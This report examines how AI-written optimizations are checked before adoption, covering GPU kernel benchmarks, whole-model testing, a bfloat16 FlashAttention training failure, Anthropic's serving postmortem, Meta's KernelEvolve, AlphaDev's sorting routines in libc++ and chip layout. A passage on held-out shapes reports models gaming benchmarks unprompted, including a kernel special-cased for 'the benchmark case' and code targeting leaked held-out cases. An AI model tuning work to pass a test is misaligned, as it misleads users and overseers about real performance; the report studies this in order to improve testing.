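Each model in this study wrote its kernels in a single turn, without seeing any test results, so the study doesn't cover search agents, which time and revise their kernels. It also doesn't cover models released since. Measurement makes a large difference to agents. In *Omokage* (2026), which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, agents without a working GPU still wrote correct kernels in 23 of 27 sessions but missed optimizations that require timing.

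Search agents have beaten stronger baselines than eager PyTorch. *KernelOPT* (Poddar and Prasad, 2026) reports average speedups over torch.compile of 1.40× on KernelBench's single operations, 1.15× on chains of operations and 1.07× on complete networks. Most of the gain came from 70 problems that improved by more than 3%. *Warpline* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to improve three expert-written production kernels, with speedups of 1.22× for attention, 1.34× for low-precision matrix multiplication and 1.58× for convolution.

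Both studies show that AI-written kernels can exceed the 0.88× average, but their baselines and checks differ from KernelBench-Verified's, so they can't show how the same models would have done with search.

### From a faster kernel to a faster system

Suppose a kernel takes a fraction *f* of a job's time and becomes *s* times as fast. Its share of the old running time shrinks from *f* to *f*/*s*, so the whole job saves:

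*r* = *f* × (1 − 1/*s*)

Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve's tiling made the Gemini kernel 23% faster and cut training time by 1%. With *s* = 1.23 and *r* = 0.01, the kernel's original share was:

*f* = 0.01 / (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.053

So the kernel took about 5% of training time. If "23%" instead means that its running time fell by 23%, then 1 − 1/*s* is 0.23 and the kernel's share, *f*, is about 4%. The 1% is probably rounded. With *s* = 1.23, a true saving between 0.5% and 1.5% would put the share between about 3% and 8%. If the share was 5%, even an infinitely fast kernel could have saved only 5% of training time.

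The formula assumes that the parts of a job run one after another, but large training systems often exchange data between chips while they calculate. If the exchange takes longer than the calculation, a faster kernel may save no time.

Agarwal and colleagues used the same formula to estimate how much generated kernels could improve seven workloads. They recorded where each one spent its time and separated operations that already had highly tuned kernels, such as matrix multiplication and attention, from those they considered open to improvement:

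| Workload | Share open to improvement | Projected saving |
|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter language model, in use | 8.9% | 1.32% |
| 14-billion-parameter language model, training | 16.1% | 2.39% |
| 14-billion-parameter language model, in use | 16.8% | 2.49% |
| Recommender, training | 41.9% | 6.21% |
| Image network, in use | 46.1% | Not given |
| Image network, training | 55.3% | Not given |
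| Recommender, in use | 58.2% | 8.63% |

The savings depend on how often a generated kernel is faster than the baseline and by how much. GPT-5.6 beat the fastest baseline on five of 12 recommender problems, or 41.7%, with a median speedup of 1.552×. For a recommender in use, the estimated saving is 0.582 × 0.417 × (1 − 1/1.552), or 8.63%. A single table-lookup kernel takes 37.4% of that workload's time, so the real saving would depend heavily on whether the model could improve that kernel.

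The paper says each projection uses results from the same domain, but its language-model figures match only the recommender results. The paper's KernelBench results, a 37% win rate and a median of 1.235×, would put the savings for language models at about 0.6% to 1.2%.

These projections also assume that nobody can improve the tuned kernels. But AlphaEvolve sped up the Gemini kernel, which was a matrix multiplication, and *Warpline* improved an attention kernel that experts had tuned. The shares in the table therefore suggest where gains are easiest, but they don't limit how large the gains can be.

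### Held-out shapes, real traffic and whole systems

A kernel can be faster only on the cases in its benchmark. Gallego's *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) ran searches with three models on 22 tasks for Apple GPUs, then timed each search's winning kernel once on a configuration the search had not used. Of 53 winners that had beaten their starting kernels, 16 did not keep their speedup on the new configuration. Two of the 16 had no room to improve because the starting kernel was already close to the hardware limit.

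Most of the others were tuned to the benchmark, though nobody had told the models to game the test. In one cryptography task, a setting called *d* was always 2 during the search. Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for that value, which it described as "the benchmark case", and got an 8.14× speedup. On the held-out configuration, where *d* was 3, the kernel ran at 0.90 times the original speed.

Held-out cases also have to stay secret. Three task descriptions had revealed their held-out cases by mistake, and four winning kernels contained special code for those cases. When Gallego removed the information and repeated the searches, that code no longer appeared.

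A company that uses only one matrix size wants the fastest kernel for that size, so tuning for a particular shape isn't always a fault. KernelBench-Verified kept shapes fixed for this reason. Records of production use show which sizes matter and how much time each operation takes.

*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from such records at Alibaba. It contains 30 operations in 440 shapes, from clusters with more than 10,000 accelerators. Five operations account for about 64% of the time, and one type of attention alone takes 36%. A simple average over the 30 would give that attention operation the same weight as one that takes very little time.

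None of the six agents tested beat the deployed kernels on the median operation. Opus 4.7 came closest, at 0.99 times their speed, followed by GPT-5.5 at 0.85. But GPT-5.5 did better on the operations that take the most time. With each operation weighted by its share of production time, it reached 10.7% of the hardware limit, compared with 5.9% for Opus 4.7. The agents had to write in an unfamiliar programming language and might have done better in a familiar one.

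Timing the whole system captures how kernels affect one another. *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI systems, and four of them produced kernels that averaged speedups of 1.6× to 6.6× over production kernels when timed in isolation. The researchers then put each system's winning kernels into 11 complete models, removing any kernel that crashed a model or corrupted its output. The average speedups fell to between 0.96× and 1.25×, and the language models stayed within 6% of their original speed.

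The speedup fell partly because the new kernels affected only a limited share of the running time, but combining them also reduced some gains. Claude Code's version of one image-recognition component was 30.3 times as fast as the original on its own, but only 7.2 times as fast once its smaller parts were also AI-written. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) likewise found an average whole-system speedup of about 1×, or almost no change, on tasks from real software projects, though some of those tasks were meant to fix bugs or add features.

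A saving as small as Gemini's 1% is hard to measure in a whole training run. Suppose training step times vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2%. Comparing 800 steps with the old tiling and 800 with the new would give a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, small enough to detect the gain. The engineers would also need to use the same machines and alternate between the two versions, since a slow machine or a busy network could easily cause a 1% difference. Novikov and colleagues don't describe how they got the 1%, so they could have measured it directly or projected it from the kernel's share of training time.

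## Testing a change inside a whole model

A kernel can match its reference, run faster, and still harm the model that uses it. Tests of a single kernel check whether each error is small, but training also depends on whether the errors tend to have the same sign. Suppose a kernel makes an error of size ε at each of *n* steps. If positive and negative errors are equally common, they mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about √*n* × ε. If they all have the same sign, the sum is *n* × ε. Over 10,000 steps, these sums are about 100ε and 10,000ε, yet a tolerance test could pass both kernels.

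Random tests can also miss failures on rare inputs. If a kernel fails on one input in a trillion, a test on a million random inputs has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding the failure. Meta's advertising systems make hundreds of trillions of predictions a day, according to *KernelEvolve* (Liao, Qin and colleagues, 2025). At that volume, the kernel would fail hundreds of times a day.

### How rounding derailed a training run

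For more than two years, people training small GPT-2 language models with FlashAttention in bfloat16 reported the same failure. Training went well for several thousand steps, then the loss (the model's error in predicting text) shot up. Standard attention or 32-bit arithmetic avoided the problem but was less efficient. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, traced it to rounding. An AI-written kernel could easily contain the same kind of error, although no AI search was involved in this case.

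The researchers first made the failure repeatable by recording the order of the training data in a failed run and reusing it. Then they changed one part of the model at a time. Turning off tiling made no difference. Training still failed when only the second of the model's 12 layers used FlashAttention, and replacing FlashAttention in that layer alone prevented the failure. They narrowed the fault to the step where the kernel multiplies the attention weights by a table of numbers called values. Computing just that product in 32 bits kept training stable.

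FlashAttention subtracts the largest score in each row before taking exponentials, so the largest weight is *e*⁰ = 1. If two scores tie for largest, two values in the sum have a weight of 1. In one column that Qiu and Yao examined, most of the values were negative. The chip adds the weighted values in 32-bit arithmetic and then rounds the total to bfloat16.

In their worked example, the total is about −4.70399. The nearest bfloat16 numbers are −4.6875 and −4.71875, with a midpoint of −4.703125. The total is just past the midpoint, so it rounds to −4.71875, and the error is:

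−4.71875 − (−4.70399) ≈ −0.0148

The total is so close to the midpoint because bfloat16 numbers are 0.015625 apart between 2 and 4 but twice as far apart between 4 and 8. Two numbers from the lower range therefore add up to either a bfloat16 number or an exact midpoint. Normally, half of the midpoints round up and half round down. Here, the other negative values add a small remainder that makes every midpoint round the same way, with an error of about −0.0148. When the two large values add up to a bfloat16 number, rounding drops the remainder, with an error of about +0.0009. If both cases were equally common, the average error would be about −0.007.

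KernelBench's 16-bit test would allow an error of 0.057 on a number this size, so it would not object.

The error then spreads to the model's weights through the backward pass, which calculates gradients (how much the loss would change if each number changed slightly). For each token, FlashAttention multiplies every output number by its gradient and adds up the products to get δ. In the columns with the largest errors, the errors and gradients were both negative, so their products were positive and δ came out too large.

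Let *e*ₜ be the error in δ for token *t*. Qiu and Yao show that the gap between the accurate gradient and the low-precision one, for a matrix that helps decide where the model attends, is:

*G*ₐ꜀꜀ᵤᵣₐₜₑ − *G*ₗₒw = α Σₜ *e*ₜ*R*ₜ

Here α is a constant and *R*ₜ is a matrix calculated from token *t*. These matrices were similar across tokens and training steps, so the gap was roughly α*R* Σₜ *e*ₜ for a single shared matrix *R*. If they had pointed in unrelated directions, the errors would have largely cancelled. Over the hundred steps before the failure, the running total of *e*ₜ stayed positive, so the updates kept pushing the weights in nearly the same direction until the weights grew abnormally large and the loss exploded.

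To test this explanation, Qiu and Yao changed the amount that FlashAttention subtracts whenever scores tie for largest, so that no weight is exactly 1. This doesn't change the answer in exact arithmetic. Training then stayed stable for 600,000 steps with each of two optimizers, and for 100,000 steps in a larger GPT-2 model. These results are strong evidence for their explanation of this failure, though they caution that other architectures, larger scales and 8-bit formats need separate study. Both the original kernel and the repaired one would pass an equivalence check that ignores rounding.

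### Comparing two versions of a model

The same methods can test a new kernel before adoption. Engineers can run one batch of data through the old and new versions and compare the gradients layer by layer to find where a difference begins. Recording the average error with its sign, as well as the largest error, helps them detect a consistent bias. If 10,000 independent errors of about 0.01 are equally likely to be positive or negative, their average will be around 0.0001, so a bias of 0.005 would be easy to see.

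The test data should come from a partly trained model. The GPT-2 failure required tied scores and a column of mostly negative values, and random inputs would rarely contain both.

Engineers can see how errors build up by training both versions from the same random seed, which gives them the same starting weights and data order. Any differences in the first few steps should be about the size of rounding errors. Later, the two runs will diverge even if both kernels are correct, because each step starts from slightly different weights.

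Training the model with the old kernel and several different seeds shows roughly how much the loss curve normally varies, and the new kernel's curve can be checked against that range. If the final loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.005, then with three runs of each version, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 0.004. The comparison would probably miss a real increase of 0.002.

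Repeating full-size runs is usually too expensive, so teams try changes on small models first. These trials can end before a failure appears. Qiu and Yao's model was still training at step 6,600, after about 3.5 billion tokens, so a 5,000-step trial would have missed the failure. Monitoring the weights as well as the loss may give an earlier warning. In the failed run, the second layer's attention weights had an abnormal spike in spectral norm, which measures how much a matrix can stretch its input.

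Benchmark scores show whether the finished model still answers questions well, but they are noisy. A model that gets 80% of 1,000 questions right has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. Using the same questions before and after the change reduces the noise in the comparison, but a kernel that causes one extra wrong answer per 200 questions could still go undetected.

For a model already in use, the last check is to release the change gradually. Engineers watch for errors, slow responses and complaints, and can return to the old version. They can keep measuring after the full rollout, as they did for Borg.

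A small release can also fail to reveal a rare fault. Suppose a million requests normally lead to 20,000 complaints. That number would vary by about 140 in either direction by chance. A fault that spoiled one request in 10,000 would add at most 100 complaints, too few to distinguish from that variation.

Reverting is also harder in training than in serving. Restoring the old kernel immediately fixes new answers from a served model, but it doesn't repair weights that the faulty kernel has already changed during training. The team has to go back to a copy of the model saved before the damage. If the errors built up slowly, the copy saved just before the loss rose may already be damaged.

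### Faults in Claude that the checks missed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three overlapping faults got past checks like these and made some of Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025. The faults didn't come from AI-discovered optimizations, but an AI-discovered change would have gone through the same release process.

One fault sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. A routine change to how the company spread requests across servers then raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Another fault, on TPU servers, came from a performance optimization that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some users who wrote in English received Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.

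The remaining fault was in Google's XLA compiler for TPUs. Claude calculates a probability for each possible next token and then picks from the most likely ones. Anthropic found these with an operation called approximate top-*k*, which is faster than an exact search but slightly less accurate.

The model calculated next-token probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler could carry out some steps in 32 bits. Different parts of the program could then rank different tokens as most likely, and occasionally the program dropped the most likely token. Anthropic added a workaround for this in December 2024. In August 2025, engineers rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, since it no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also hidden a compiler bug that made the approximate top-*k* operation return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

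Testing the operation alone could easily have missed this bug, because the bug's behaviour depended on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic already ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers try the models, and released changes to a small group first. The evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The routing fault first affected only 0.8% of requests, so even a drop of 10 percentage points in accuracy on those requests would have lowered overall accuracy by just 0.08 points.

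User reports led to the discovery, but slowly. The faults caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the reports seemed contradictory. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. Anthropic reversed the token-selection change for one model on September 4 and for another on September 12. It then switched to an exact top-*k* operation and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

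The company also said it would use more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve users. A benchmark run on a correctly configured test server can't detect that some users' requests are going to the wrong server.

### KernelEvolve at Meta

Meta uses AI-written kernels in its advertising models. Its KernelEvolve system uses language models to write kernels for Nvidia and AMD GPUs and for Meta's own chips, then searches for faster versions. A paper by Liao and colleagues describes the tests in some detail. A later blog post, Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), gives larger results with less explanation.

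An engineer specifies the operation, the chip and a performance goal. Each candidate from the search contains a PyTorch reference, the new kernel, and code that creates test inputs. A fixed program turns these into test scripts, so the language model doesn't write the comparison, but it does seem to write the reference and the inputs. If it misunderstood the operation, it could make the same mistake in the reference and the kernel, and the comparison wouldn't catch it. Engineers would have to check the reference separately.

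The comparison uses a tolerance that depends on the number format. A kernel that fails scores zero, and one that passes scores its speedup over compiled PyTorch code. Several profilers then record where a kernel spends its time, and the language model uses this data to choose what to change. The data can show why a kernel is slow, but not whether its answers are right.

The paper includes a complete test script for one operation, a convolution used on sequences of user events. The script's tolerance is fairly strict. With its inputs, a typical output is about 0.05 in size, and the test allows an error of about 0.25% of that value. KernelBench's 16-bit tolerance would allow about 20%.

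The test inputs are less demanding. Meta couldn't publish production data, so the script draws normally distributed numbers from one fixed seed. Liao and colleagues describe this data as matching the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of the original, but the printed code sets only the mean and standard deviation. Real data could contain extreme values that this test would almost never produce. The script tests six batch sizes, but each smaller batch reuses the first part of the largest one.

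The script also tests only the forward calculation. KernelEvolve requires a backward calculation for kernels used in training, but the script gives no example of how Meta tests one. The script rejects a kernel if its accuracy result is zero but accepts one if the result is missing. TritonBench, the underlying test software, may always supply a result, but it would be safer for the script to require one.

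For production, KernelEvolve selects kernels by input size and falls back to existing code where the new kernel is slower. At the main production size, for example, the convolution kernel was 1.62 times as fast as the better PyTorch version in 16-bit arithmetic, but it was only about half as fast as PyTorch at a much larger size that the search had not targeted. The fallback prevents slowdowns, but Liao and colleagues don't describe a similar mechanism for wrong answers.

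Another kernel shows why a whole-model test might be necessary. It looks up IDs in a sorted table and returns 0 for any it can't find. The search always takes 20 steps, which is enough for about a million entries, and the published timings use tables of up to 10,000. If a table grew well past a million entries, the kernel would probably return 0 for some IDs that are in the table. This wouldn't cause a crash, but it could make the model's predictions slightly worse. The system may well block tables that large, but the paper mentions only the limit.

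The two accounts differ in how much support they give for each claim:

| | Described in detail | Stated only in summary |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Comparison within a tolerance, with one full script | "Bitwise accuracy" against references |
| Single kernels | Timings for several production operations | Every KernelBench kernel faster than PyTorch |
| Whole models | No measurement method | Over 60% more inference throughput for one ads model; over 25% more training throughput for another |
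| Release | Fallback to existing code where a new kernel is slower | Continuous validation and safe rollout |

The claim of bitwise accuracy is probably a mistake, since it would mean that every output was identical to the reference, and the printed script allows differences. The blog post and the paper also report that KernelEvolve passed all 250 KernelBench problems, but a pass doesn't guarantee that a kernel is correct, because KernelBench has accepted kernels that return only zeros.

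The 60% gain is plausible but hard to assess, because Meta doesn't identify the kernels behind it or explain how it measured the whole model. If a model handles 60% more requests in the same time, each request takes about 37.5% less time, so the replaced kernels must have taken up at least that share of the original running time. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, operations open to improvement took 58.2% of a recommender's time. If Meta's model were similar, those operations would have to run about 2.8 times as fast on average to produce the gain. Some but not all of Liao and colleagues' kernels exceeded that speedup.

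Neither account describes comparing the whole model's predictions before and after a kernel change, or releasing the change in stages while monitoring for wrong outputs. Liao and colleagues list a failure analysis among their paper's contributions, but no section is devoted to it. Meta's *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026) describes human oversight at important decisions in a related system that runs experiments on ad models, though that oversight may not cover kernel releases. Worse ad predictions would cost Meta money, so the company very likely tests for them, but outsiders can't tell how.

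Meta regularly rebuilds its test environments with the latest compiler and supporting software, so it tests new kernels with current tools. But an update could break a kernel that passed months earlier, and neither account explains whether Meta retests its deployed kernels after each update.

### Faults in production

There appears to be no public report from 2026 that traces a fault in production training or serving to an AI-written kernel. But Oliaro and colleagues found that such kernels broke complete models in experiments.

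The lack of reports is weak evidence that frequent, obvious failures haven't occurred in widely used services. It is much weaker evidence against small losses of quality or failures inside a company. If each production fault had a 1 in 20 chance of becoming public, there would be about a 36% chance of seeing no reports even after 20 faults. Nobody can turn the lack of reports into a failure rate, because both the real share of faults that become public and the number of AI-written kernels in use are unknown.

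Finding the cause is also difficult. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported complaints about the coding tool Claude Code, including one from a senior AI executive at AMD who called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks." Such complaints can reveal a problem, but not whether a kernel, a setting or the model itself caused it, let alone whether an AI wrote the code at fault.

Open-source projects may provide better evidence, because outsiders can read the code, follow its bug reports and test it in a complete model, which they can't do with Meta's advertising systems. *Kernel-Smith*, a paper on a system that evolves kernels, reports that code from the system has gone into SGLang and LMDeploy, two open-source projects for running language models.

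## Code review and gradual release: AlphaDev's routines in the C++ library

AlphaDev's exhaustive test showed that its routines sort correctly, but a library also has to suit programs that its maintainers have never seen. People sort unusual data or supply their own rules for comparing items, and a routine that is fast on random integers may slow their programs down. LLVM's developers reviewed AlphaDev's code in public, so anyone can see what the reviewers asked and how the code changed in response.

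### Three routines for libc++

The standard sorting function in C++ is std::sort, and libc++ is LLVM's version of the C++ library. For a long list, libc++ uses quicksort, which picks one item (the pivot), moves smaller items to one side and larger ones to the other, and then repeats this on each side. When a piece has three, four or five items, a special routine sorts it. Making these routines faster can therefore speed up long sorts too.

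Gelmi (2022) proposed AlphaDev's versions of three sorting routines for integers in *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* on January 24, 2022. The old versions contain branches, where the processor takes one path or another depending on a comparison. Processors predict which path to take and lose time when the prediction is wrong. AlphaDev's versions avoid this delay by using conditional moves instead of branches.

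Gelmi ran libc++'s benchmarks on isolated machines with Intel Skylake, AMD and ARM processors. The benchmarks sorted random 32-bit and 64-bit unsigned integers in lists of up to 262,144 items, and Gelmi reported a statistically significant improvement across the range. With enough repetitions, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. In a later ARM test of another data type, the old and new code's timings differed by 0.36% on lists of one item, which need no sorting, and the p-value rounded to zero.

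*Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* (Kutenin, 2022), by a Google engineer who worked on std::sort, puts the gain at about 2–3% and attributes most of it to removing branches. AlphaDev also saved one of 18 instructions when sorting three items and three of 46 when sorting five, but Kutenin doubts that a benchmark would show the difference. Engineers already knew how to write branchless sorts, so a fair test of AlphaDev's own contribution would compare its routine with a branchless one written by a person. Kutenin doesn't give timings for that comparison.

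### Where the new code may run

Two days after the submission, Klauser and O'Dwyer noticed weak results for lists of four items. O'Dwyer was willing to accept them in exchange for faster sorting of long lists. Gelmi replied that the new code did very well on random lists of four, and that the weak results came from benchmarks that sort the same ordering repeatedly. In such a test, the processor soon predicts every branch correctly, which removes the old code's main disadvantage. Gelmi suspected that real programs rarely sort the same ordering repeatedly.

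Some programs probably do sort data that arrives in the same order each time. Kutenin describes a very common call in Google's software that sorts the fields of a message by number. Programmers often declare those fields nearly in order, and a service that handles many messages of one type could sort the same sequence repeatedly. However, this call has its own comparison function, so it would keep using the old routines under the conditions the reviewers eventually agreed on.

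Klauser also asked why the patch covered only integers. Gelmi extended it to floating-point numbers and added benchmarks for them. Klauser then suggested including any small type that is quick to copy, such as one that holds either an integer or nothing. Gelmi tried that type and found almost no difference on Skylake, but on ARM the new code was about 14% slower for both four and five items. The compiler apparently hadn't produced conditional moves for it.

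The cost of comparing two items turned out to matter as well. The old routines stop early when they can, while AlphaDev's always make the same number of comparisons. The averages below are for random orderings without ties:

| Items | Comparisons, old code | Average, old code | Comparisons, AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2–3 | 2.67 | 3 |
| 4 | 3–6 | 4.92 | 5 |
| 5 | 4–10 | 7.72 | 9 |

Suppose a wrong guess wastes 15 processor cycles. For five items, AlphaDev's routine makes about 1.3 more comparisons than the old code. If each comparison takes one cycle, avoiding a single wrong guess saves more time than the extra comparisons add. If each takes 100 cycles, the extra comparisons add about 128 cycles. The old code makes fewer than eight guesses on average, so it would lose only about 116 cycles even if all of them were wrong.

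O'Dwyer gave the example of sorting integers by values looked up in another table. Gelmi expected the new code to slow down sorts with complicated comparisons like this one, but a rule based only on data type would still have allowed the new code in those sorts. Dionne, who maintains libc++, pointed out the problem on March 23 and suggested using the new code only with simple comparisons.

Gelmi made that change a week later. The branchless routines were now used only for integers or floating-point numbers that take up no more space than a memory address, are stored next to one another, and are sorted with C++'s standard "less than" or "greater than". Some programs that would have benefited still get the old code, such as those whose programmers wrote an equivalent "less than" by hand, because the library checks only for the standard comparisons.

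Dionne accepted the patch on April 6 and called it a "no-brainer" now that it was more conservative. Klauser committed it on April 8, 74 days after Gelmi submitted it.

### Tests that had to change

O'Dwyer was also concerned about unnecessary copying. In C++, a comparison function can be an object that carries data, perhaps a large table. If one part of the library passes this object to another in the wrong way, the program copies it on every call. The list is still sorted correctly, but the copying wastes time, and if the object counts comparisons, the count may be wrong.

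The library already had a test for unnecessary copies, and O'Dwyer expected Gelmi's patch to fail it. In February, O'Dwyer asked why the test still passed and requested a new case that would catch the problem. O'Dwyer guessed that the test's inputs never reached the faulty lines. Gelmi's next revision changed that test. In later versions of the library, the calls specify the comparison's type explicitly, which prevents the copying.

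Dionne said that the tests of std::sort "might be lacking quite a bit". The patch would send plain numbers and other data through different code, so a test that sorted only integers could miss a bug in the code for other data. Dionne asked for tests with other types of data and with items that aren't stored next to one another.

Gelmi added a test with pairs of integers. The expanded tests check that the output is in order and also that it contains the same items as the input. The faulty program that turned 4, 3, 2, 1 into 2, 2, 3, 4 would have passed a check of order alone. The first version of the patch changed only the sorting code, while the committed version also changed a benchmark file and two test files.

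In January, Klauser and O'Dwyer had both written that they hadn't yet looked closely at the code's logic. This was less risky than usual because a computer can test the code on every possible ordering of five items. The reviewers' most useful questions were about whether and how the routines would fit into the library, since AlphaDev's search had never tested that.

### Replacing the whole algorithm at Google

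Meanwhile, Google engineers were preparing a bigger change to how quicksort splits a list. Vaish committed it to LLVM in December 2022 and reported up to 50% better performance when sorting numbers (*std::sort*, 2022). Most of the trouble Kutenin describes came from preparing for this wider replacement, not from AlphaDev's routines.

The biggest problem was ties. If a program uses std::sort to sort customers by city, C++ doesn't specify the order of two customers in the same city. But people come to depend on the order a given version produces, often without knowing it. Many of Google's tests compared a program's output with a saved copy, so they failed when tied items changed places.

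To find these tests, the engineers shuffled each list before sorting it, so that tied items came out in a different order from one run to the next. A test that depends on the order of two tied items then has about an even chance of failing in each run, and about a one in 17 million chance of passing 24 runs in a row. Over dozens of runs of all Google's tests, the team found a couple of thousand that depended on the order, and fixing them took about a year.

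Finding the call responsible for a failure was harder, since even a small project can call std::sort hundreds of times. The engineers replaced the calls one at a time with std::stable_sort, which keeps tied items in their original order. If the test then passed, the call they had just replaced was probably the cause. Some teams kept the stable version even though it was 10–15% slower in Google's benchmarks and needed extra memory.

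AlphaDev's routines can also swap equal items, but they handle only plain numbers, so swapping two 7s has no visible effect. Floating-point zero is an exception because it can be positive or negative. For the list 0, −0, 5, the old routine keeps the order, while AlphaDev's returns −0, 0, 5. C++ allows both results, but a test that compares printed output could detect the difference.

Ties can also make a gradual release riskier. Releasing a change to a few machines first normally limits the damage, but if two machines are supposed to give the same answer and only one has the new sort, they can disagree. Kutenin gives the example of a service that compares checksums with another service that hasn't been updated. A mismatch could cause errors or even data loss. In a couple of places, Google had to restore the old sorting code temporarily to give teams time to move to the new version.

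The engineers also found comparison functions that broke C++'s rules. A common mistake is to write "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". At the time, libc++ sorted up to 30 simple items with insertion sort, where this mistake usually did no harm. For longer lists, it used quicksort, which scans past every item less than the pivot. The scan doesn't check for the end of the list because it should stop at the pivot or an equal item. With the faulty comparison, it may continue past the end and crash the program, a failure that tests on short lists would not have revealed.

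A complete check for such mistakes has to examine every group of three items, or about 10¹⁸ groups for a list of a million. Google checked at most 20 items in each call, which meant examining no more than 8,000 groups. Google found several hundred bugs in the whole effort, some of them critical.

Programs outside Google had the same kinds of bugs. After Vaish's change, some programs with faulty comparison functions began to read past the end of a list, and LLVM withdrew the change from version 16. Dionne then added checks to stop such reads, but they work only if users turn them on, and Dionne estimated that 99.9% don't. AlphaDev's small routines can't cause this failure because they always read the same three, four or five positions, whatever the comparison returns.

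### A simplification that changed performance

The sorting code has changed since AlphaDev's routines were added. *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit* (Klauser, 2024) reorganised how the library chooses between the branchless and ordinary routines. LLVM added the patch, which was meant as a cleanup, on August 27, 2024. Three weeks later, Di Bella reported that sorting lists of about 300 items or fewer had become roughly 20% slower.

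Klauser preferred to fix the problem without removing the patch because the results were still correct. Kornienko then reported slowdowns of 5% to 25%, depending on the platform, and speedups of 1.3 to 2 times for lists of more than 5,000 items. Kornienko's production code used shorter lists, so it didn't benefit. Dionne suggested reverting the patch and splitting it up to isolate the cause. On September 20, another user, eaeltsin, wrote that the uncertainty was blocking internal releases, and Dionne reverted the patch that day.

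In October, Kutenin argued for restoring the faster code first and then adjusting the list length at which the library switches to it. Kutenin warned that small benchmarks can mislead because their data is already in fast memory. When Google first introduced branch-free splitting, sorting improved by 10–15% across its machines, although the benchmarks had predicted much more. Klauser restored the patch on October 30 because it also fixed an earlier slowdown on large inputs.

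Whether that was the right decision depends on the lengths of the lists people sort. If sorting became 20% slower for short lists and twice as fast for long ones, a program that spends 95% of its sorting time on short lists would take about 17% longer to sort, while one that divides its time equally between the two would take 15% less.

Kutenin wrote that the earlier slowdown, from 2023, had gone unnoticed by accident. The code in Klauser's patch suggests a cause. The old code treated a comparison as simple only if it was given a reference to a standard comparison, but libc++'s precompiled sort supplied the comparison itself. The check would therefore have failed even for an ordinary "less than", and the precompiled sort would have used neither the faster splitting nor AlphaDev's routines. Lists would still have been sorted correctly, so only a speed test could have revealed the problem.

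The patch also seems to contain a small mistake. It makes the three-item routine report whether it moved anything, but AlphaDev's version in the patch reports a move for every input, even a sorted list such as 1, 2, 3. This doesn't affect the sorting, but code that uses the report to skip work on sorted lists would lose that shortcut. A test of all 13 orderings of three items would reveal the mistake only if it also checked the report.

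LLVM's sorting code still contained AlphaDev's branchless routines in January 2025, and a later copy of the source still selects them. People have changed the code around them several times.

### Human review when AI writes most of the code

Reviewers' time was already limited in 2022. Dionne's comments of March 23 began with thanks for a reminder, even though the patch contained only three short routines. AI systems now produce far more code than AlphaDev did. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) takes the figure in its title from a securities filing by Anthropic. According to the same filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

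An engineer who spent four hours a week reviewing code in 2024 would need 180 hours a week to read 45 times as much at the same speed, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. Anthropic's engineers now write less code themselves, so they have more time for review, but not nearly enough to read everything as closely as before. Some of the extra code may be tests or other material that needs less attention.

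According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This figure doesn't measure how many changes people reviewed, because someone can steer an AI system without reading all its code, and a reviewer may read a change that needed no steering.

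Automated checks can replace some manual review. Once Google's engineers had written the code that shuffles lists, they could run it on every test without anyone reading the programs involved. Language models can also review code, as they do in CodeEvolve, but they may miss the same problems as the model that wrote it.

Questions like O'Dwyer's about slow comparisons are harder to answer automatically, because the answers depend on how people use the library. Limiting where new code runs makes these questions easier to answer. Once AlphaDev's routines handled only plain numbers with standard comparisons, the reviewers no longer had to consider every comparison function a C++ programmer might write.

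## Checking chip layouts and circuits before manufacture

Chip designers can't undo a mistake after manufacture the way LLVM's maintainers could undo a slow sorting change by reverting a patch. Factories print each layer of a chip through a patterned plate called a mask. Correcting a bad connection usually takes new masks and months of waiting, and every chip already made keeps the fault. Software can sometimes work around it, for example by switching off the faulty part or slowing the clock, but the chip is then worth less than planned. Engineers therefore do most of their checking before tape-out, when they send the design to the factory.

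The checks engineers need to run depend on what the search changed. A new layout moves components and wires but doesn't change the circuit's logic, which determines its output for each input. A poor layout therefore usually makes the chip slower, less energy-efficient or impossible to wire up. It can also cause wrong answers, because a signal that travels too far may arrive after the chip has read the old value. AlphaChip changes only layouts, but AlphaEvolve has rewritten a circuit's logic, which means engineers also have to show that the new circuit computes the same thing as the old one.

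### How AlphaChip scores a layout

A chip block contains macros, which are large ready-made components such as memories, and standard cells, which are tiny logic gates. AlphaChip places the macros. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021).

AlphaChip first divides the block into a grid and groups the standard cells into clusters. Google's public test case, a small processor called Ariane, has 133 macros and about 83,000 standard cells in 799 clusters. A neural network places the macros one at a time, each centred on a grid cell. A simpler program then positions the clusters, pulling connected components together and pushing overlapping ones apart. Finally, AlphaChip scores the complete layout, and training adjusts the network to produce layouts with better scores.

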